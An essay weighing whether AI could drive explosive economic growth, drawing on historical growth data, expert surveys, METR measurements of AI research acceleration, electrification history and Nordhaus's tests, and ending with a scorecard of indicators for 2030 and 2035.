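Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that data about the distant past are too poor to support the argument from long-run acceleration. Many ancient population figures are little better than guesses, and a few jumps, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, may explain the record as well as one smooth acceleration does.

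Nobody knows the world's population or income in 800 to within 20%, and an error of that size would change the shape of DeLong's growth curve. In his series, technology grew by 0.060% a year from 1000 BC to AD 150, by 0.007% from then until 800, and by 0.056% from 800 to 1500. If the true index for 800 was 20% higher than he guesses, the last two rates become 0.035% and 0.030%, and the long pause between 150 and 800 disappears.

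The required growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in DeLong's index for 8000 BC. If that figure is off by a factor of two in either direction, Cotra's forecast still requires growth of 24% to 31% a year.

A reader of Second Thoughts noted that world output has grown exponentially since 1950, without the growth rate rising further. This counts against extending the long-run curve, as the 1960 forecast did. It is not evidence against growth accelerating again if the loop were restored, because extra output had already stopped leading to extra people.

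| Premise | Who relies on it | What the historical measurements show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth can become many times faster | Those who expect explosive growth | Supported. Technology has grown about 12 times as fast since 1870 as it did in 1500–1770. |
| Growth speeds up automatically as the world economy gets larger | Some of those who expect explosive growth | Doubtful. The old data are poor, and growth has not kept accelerating since 1950. |
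| Major inventions leave growth near 2% | Sceptics | Supported for the United States since 1870, but only for inventions that still needed people. |
| Ideas get harder to find | Mostly sceptics | Supported since 1930, when people did the research. |
| AI and robots will do every essential task | Those who expect explosive growth | Not tested. No past technology has done this. |
| Tasks that machines cannot do will keep limiting output | Sceptics | Partly supported, but past values of *σ* may not hold once AI does most work. |
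| AI research effort can expand without getting in its own way | Those who expect explosive growth | Not tested beyond the number of human researchers. |

### What economists and AI experts expect

Respondents to the latest large survey gave answers close to the sceptics'. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and, according to the summary on beSpacific, covered 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy research, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary Americans. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast long-run growth of 1.7%.

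The researchers also asked about a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in this scenario, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

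Growth of 5.3% for 25 years would double total output 1.9 times. The output test requires output per person to double 4.2 times in five years, so even the AI experts' median answer for a world where AI has advanced very quickly falls far short. But the median can hide a minority who expect explosive growth, and unprecedented events are hard to forecast.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the Technological Richter Scale survey described earlier, in which a different group of experts gave AI a 35% chance of at least matching the Industrial Revolution's impact by 2040. The two groups may disagree, or they may expect much of AI's effect not to show up in GDP.

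## Checking early whether change on this scale has begun

The five dimensions will not show which side is right about growth until late. The claim allows any five-year run that ends by December 2050, so the run could start as late as January 2046. The claim could therefore come true even if all five dimensions look ordinary in 2045.

Anyone who wants to detect such a change early has to watch the steps that lead up to it. If AI is going to change the world this much, the signs should appear in roughly this order, with some overlap: AI learns to do more kinds of work, research speeds up, companies build more chips and data centres, robots take over physical work, including building robots, output per worker rises, and finally daily life changes. People who expect explosive growth think each step will lead to the next, while sceptics expect the sequence to stall somewhere.

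Each step needs a number, because people use the same words for very different milestones. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel where about seven of the ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything people can. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked how both could be true, some replied that such AI had more or less arrived already.

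### What AI can do

The length of software task that AI can complete is a convenient indicator of ability. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on a revised set of tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old set. Over a year, the first rate gives a 17-fold rise and the second a 10-fold rise, although the AI systems were improving at the same pace in both cases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of them.

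A reasonable threshold is for AI to complete, with 80% reliability, a task that takes an expert a working month, or about 167 hours. In spring 2026, METR's figure at that reliability was just over three hours. If it doubles every 89 days, AI will reach a month in late 2027, and if every 109 days, in early 2028. Confirming this may be difficult, because timing a month-long task requires paying experts to spend a month on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

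Unsolved problems in mathematics are a ready-made test of AI. In 2026, AI proved several conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs are better evidence of ability than a high exam score, because the AI could not have found them in its training data.

### How fast research is going

Faster AI research is stronger evidence for explosive growth than AI ability alone, because the argument for explosive growth depends on AI helping to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Extra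 computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

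Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for the overall pace of AI progress to double, AI would have to multiply research labour by much more than two. AI improves through more computing power and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

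OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If these tasks represented all of a researcher's work, and the agents' successes took no human time, the researcher would be at most 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires AI to remove 90% of the time. Agents can also speed up tasks that a person has to finish, and the two companies may differ, but the comparison is a reason to doubt the higher figure. The agents are also expensive, with the median OpenAI researcher using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of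 training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest use at $23,000.

### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials should be more reliable than staff reports, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

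METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to put up with the rules. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest gains from the data, so AI probably helped more than METR measured.

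METR then ran a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that gave all participants eight hours to make the same training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole, and only on one task. But the design avoids the problem of programmers refusing to work without AI, because both groups use it, and others could repeat the test with each new model.

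Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced or to employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was review, as colleagues took longer to check the code, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision.

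Published discoveries were similarly uneven by August 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace around January 2026. People were finding security flaws in software much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the pace of discovering better algorithms and designs had not changed dramatically. The finding about mathematics predates AI's proofs of some of the best-known conjectures. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that scientific papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. The largest effect he saw was more research about language models.

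METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), provides a good threshold for research speed. It asked forecasters whether AI progress would run at three times its usual pace over some two-year period before 2029, with progress measured by "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency. That pace would produce six years of ordinary progress in two years, but it would still be far below the 39-fold acceleration across all technology that the five-century claim implies.

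### From discovery to a changed world

A mathematical proof is finished once a person or a computer has checked it. Nobody has to build a factory, train staff or obtain a licence. AI can therefore transform mathematics years before it transforms the economy, so a run of famous proofs is weak evidence about economic output.

Electric power shows how long a new technology can take to spread and raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920, and factory productivity rose unusually fast in the 1920s.

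Electric motors worked long before factories could make good use of them. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. To do this, they had to replace buildings that were still usable and teach managers a new way to run a factory.

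The companies that Chen and Stratton studied resemble the factories that adopted electricity but kept their shafts. They have a powerful new tool in an organisation designed around the old one, and all the work still passes through a human reviewer. If AI took as long as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the surge in productivity would come in the 2060s, too late for the five-century claim.

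There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, 38 years after Edison's power station opened. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's people, within three years of its release. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that one AI agent, Anthropic's year-old Claude Code, had written about 4% of code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

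These figures count users, but the slow part of electrification was reorganising work, not getting access. Three years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of American workers used generative AI at work, most of them in jobs organised much as before. Unlike an electric motor, AI may be able to help with the reorganisation, though people disagree widely about how much difference this will make. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who want AI to go faster often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, while many who fear it expect an upheaval within five years or even weeks. Both groups might accept about the same speed, even though one is trying to accelerate AI and the other to slow it down.

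### Construction and robots

The electricity that data centres use is a better indicator than spending on AI. Spending is already enormous, but it reflects what investors expect rather than what AI has achieved, while companies have to build and run the machines to use the electricity. The International Energy Agency's forecast, discussed earlier, implies that electricity use will grow by 14% a year until 2030. If it grew by 31% a year instead, it would reach 1,900 terawatt-hours, twice the forecast, which would support those who expect a faster expansion.

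Data centres alone cannot produce explosive growth. DeLong estimates that capital is worth about three years' output. If that ratio held, an economy growing by 30% a year would have to add capital worth 90% of its output every year, leaving almost nothing to consume. Growth that fast requires machines that cost far less to build relative to what they produce, which probably means robots making robots.

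About 4.7 million industrial robots were working in the world's factories in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. A 25% rise in one year would suggest that something had changed, and 50% a year would be close to the pace explosive growth requires. A count of robots misses improvements in what each one can do, so it will understate progress if general-purpose machines replace simple arms.

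Cotra would rather watch factories, especially those that make chips and chip-making equipment, than driverless taxis or humanoid robots, which get more attention. She suggests starting with an easier product such as solar panels, by finding a plant that has thoroughly adopted AI and measuring how much faster it produces them. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so AI can clearly handle some difficult physical work among the public. Humanoid robots are mostly still in trials. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains that removing the last worker matters because going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Driverless taxis have removed the last worker from driving, but people still clean, repair and remotely assist the cars. Fleet size is also a poor measure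 of whether robots are building more robots, since people can build a large fleet in an ordinary factory.

### Productivity and jobs

Cotra calls observed productivity "a very late but also very clear signal". She was talking about AI companies, but the description also fits whole economies. American output per hour worked has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War, and it rose by between 2% and 3% in 2024. One good year proves little, because productivity often jumps when companies cut staff in a recession or when demand recovers afterwards. An average of 4% over three years would be harder to dismiss, and 10% would be far above anything the United States has sustained in peacetime.

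Employment is a useful check on everyday life, since paid work takes up more of an office worker's waking day than anything else. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job. The share fell to about 70% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, and then recovered. A fall below 75% that lasted a full year without a recession would suggest that AI was replacing workers faster than they could find other jobs. Continued high employment would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that AI had changed little or that people had moved into new jobs while AI did most of what they used to do.

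### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus tried to answer the same question using American economic statistics, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. He defines a "singularity" as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, companies produce output with labour and with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The result depends on how easily companies can substitute one for the other. If they are poor substitutes, labour becomes a weak link, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If they are good substitutes, companies use more and more information capital, which helps produce still more of it, and growth keeps accelerating. In his example, capital improves by 10% a year, the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

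| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No: it has grown slightly more slowly |
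| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes, but not for computers in the latest years |
| Statistics are hiding rapid growth | No: industries outside computing show no broad acceleration |

He then extended the two positive trends. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If the recent trend continued, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share.

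Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes. The model therefore leaves out the route that most concerns AI researchers today, in which AI speeds up innovation. Extending the trends in a straight line is also a strange way to estimate when an acceleration will happen. If AI became able in 2032 to replace workers in most jobs, capital's share of income could rise much faster than it did between 2000 and 2015.

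The tests are good evidence that, as of 2015, computers were not about to cause explosive growth, but they provide little evidence about AI systems that did not exist then. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021 and posted its data and code (Nordhaus 2021), so either side can rerun the tests as new figures come out. Productivity growth and capital's share of income are the two most worth updating, because both should change if AI starts replacing labour on a large scale.

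### A scorecard for 2030 and 2035

| Indicator | Latest value | Threshold by end of 2030 | Threshold by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: software task AI completes with 80% reliability | About 3 hours (spring 2026) | A working month | A working year |
| Research: pace of AI progress compared with before AI helped | About 2 times at Anthropic (October 2026) | 3 times, for two years | 10 times, for two years |
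| Construction: electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 1,900 TWh | 7,500 TWh |
| Robots: yearly growth in working industrial robots | 9% (2024) | 25% | 50% |
| Productivity: growth in American output per hour | About 2% a year (long-run average) | 4% a year over three years | 10% a year over three years |
| Daily life: Americans aged 25–54 with a job | About 80% | Below 75% for a year | Below 65% for a year |

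The thresholds are judgements, and the two sides could change them before they start. They should also write down how likely they think each result is, because the same result can be strong evidence in one row and weak evidence in another. Suppose someone who expects explosive growth gives the 2030 capability threshold a 95% chance of being met, and a sceptic gives it 70%. A pass would favour explosive growth by only 95 to 70, or 1.4 to 1, while a failure would favour the sceptic by 30 to 5, or 6 to 1. For the 2035 productivity threshold, the chances might be 40% and 2%. A pass would then favour explosive growth by 20 to 1, while a failure would favour the sceptic by only 1.6 to 1.

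Where the sequence stops is therefore more informative than the number of thresholds passed. If AI passes the thresholds for capability and research but robots and productivity barely change, the sceptics' argument about bottlenecks will look much stronger, but it will be hard to maintain if robots and productivity pass their thresholds too.

Some rows could give a false alarm. A long recession or a wave of early retirement could push employment below its threshold without AI, and companies could build data centres that they later regret. Other rows could miss a real change. Data centres may do far more work with the same electricity, and new goods could hold down measured productivity, as in Trammell's examples. AI companies may keep their best systems and results to themselves, so Cotra wants them to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release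 a product. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since requiring people to approve every change limits how fast the work can go.

Both sides also have to name the source for each row and keep to it. For data centres, switching from the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimate to the Energy Institute's would look like a 62% rise with no real change. The research row depends on access that only the companies can give, and METR's estimate for Anthropic already ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. An auditor both sides trust would have to see the unredacted evidence.

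If no threshold is met in 2035, more than ten years would still remain before the last possible run begins. Anyone who expected rapid change in the early 2030s should then think the five-century claim considerably less likely, but someone who expected AI to match people only in the 2040s should lower their estimate much less.
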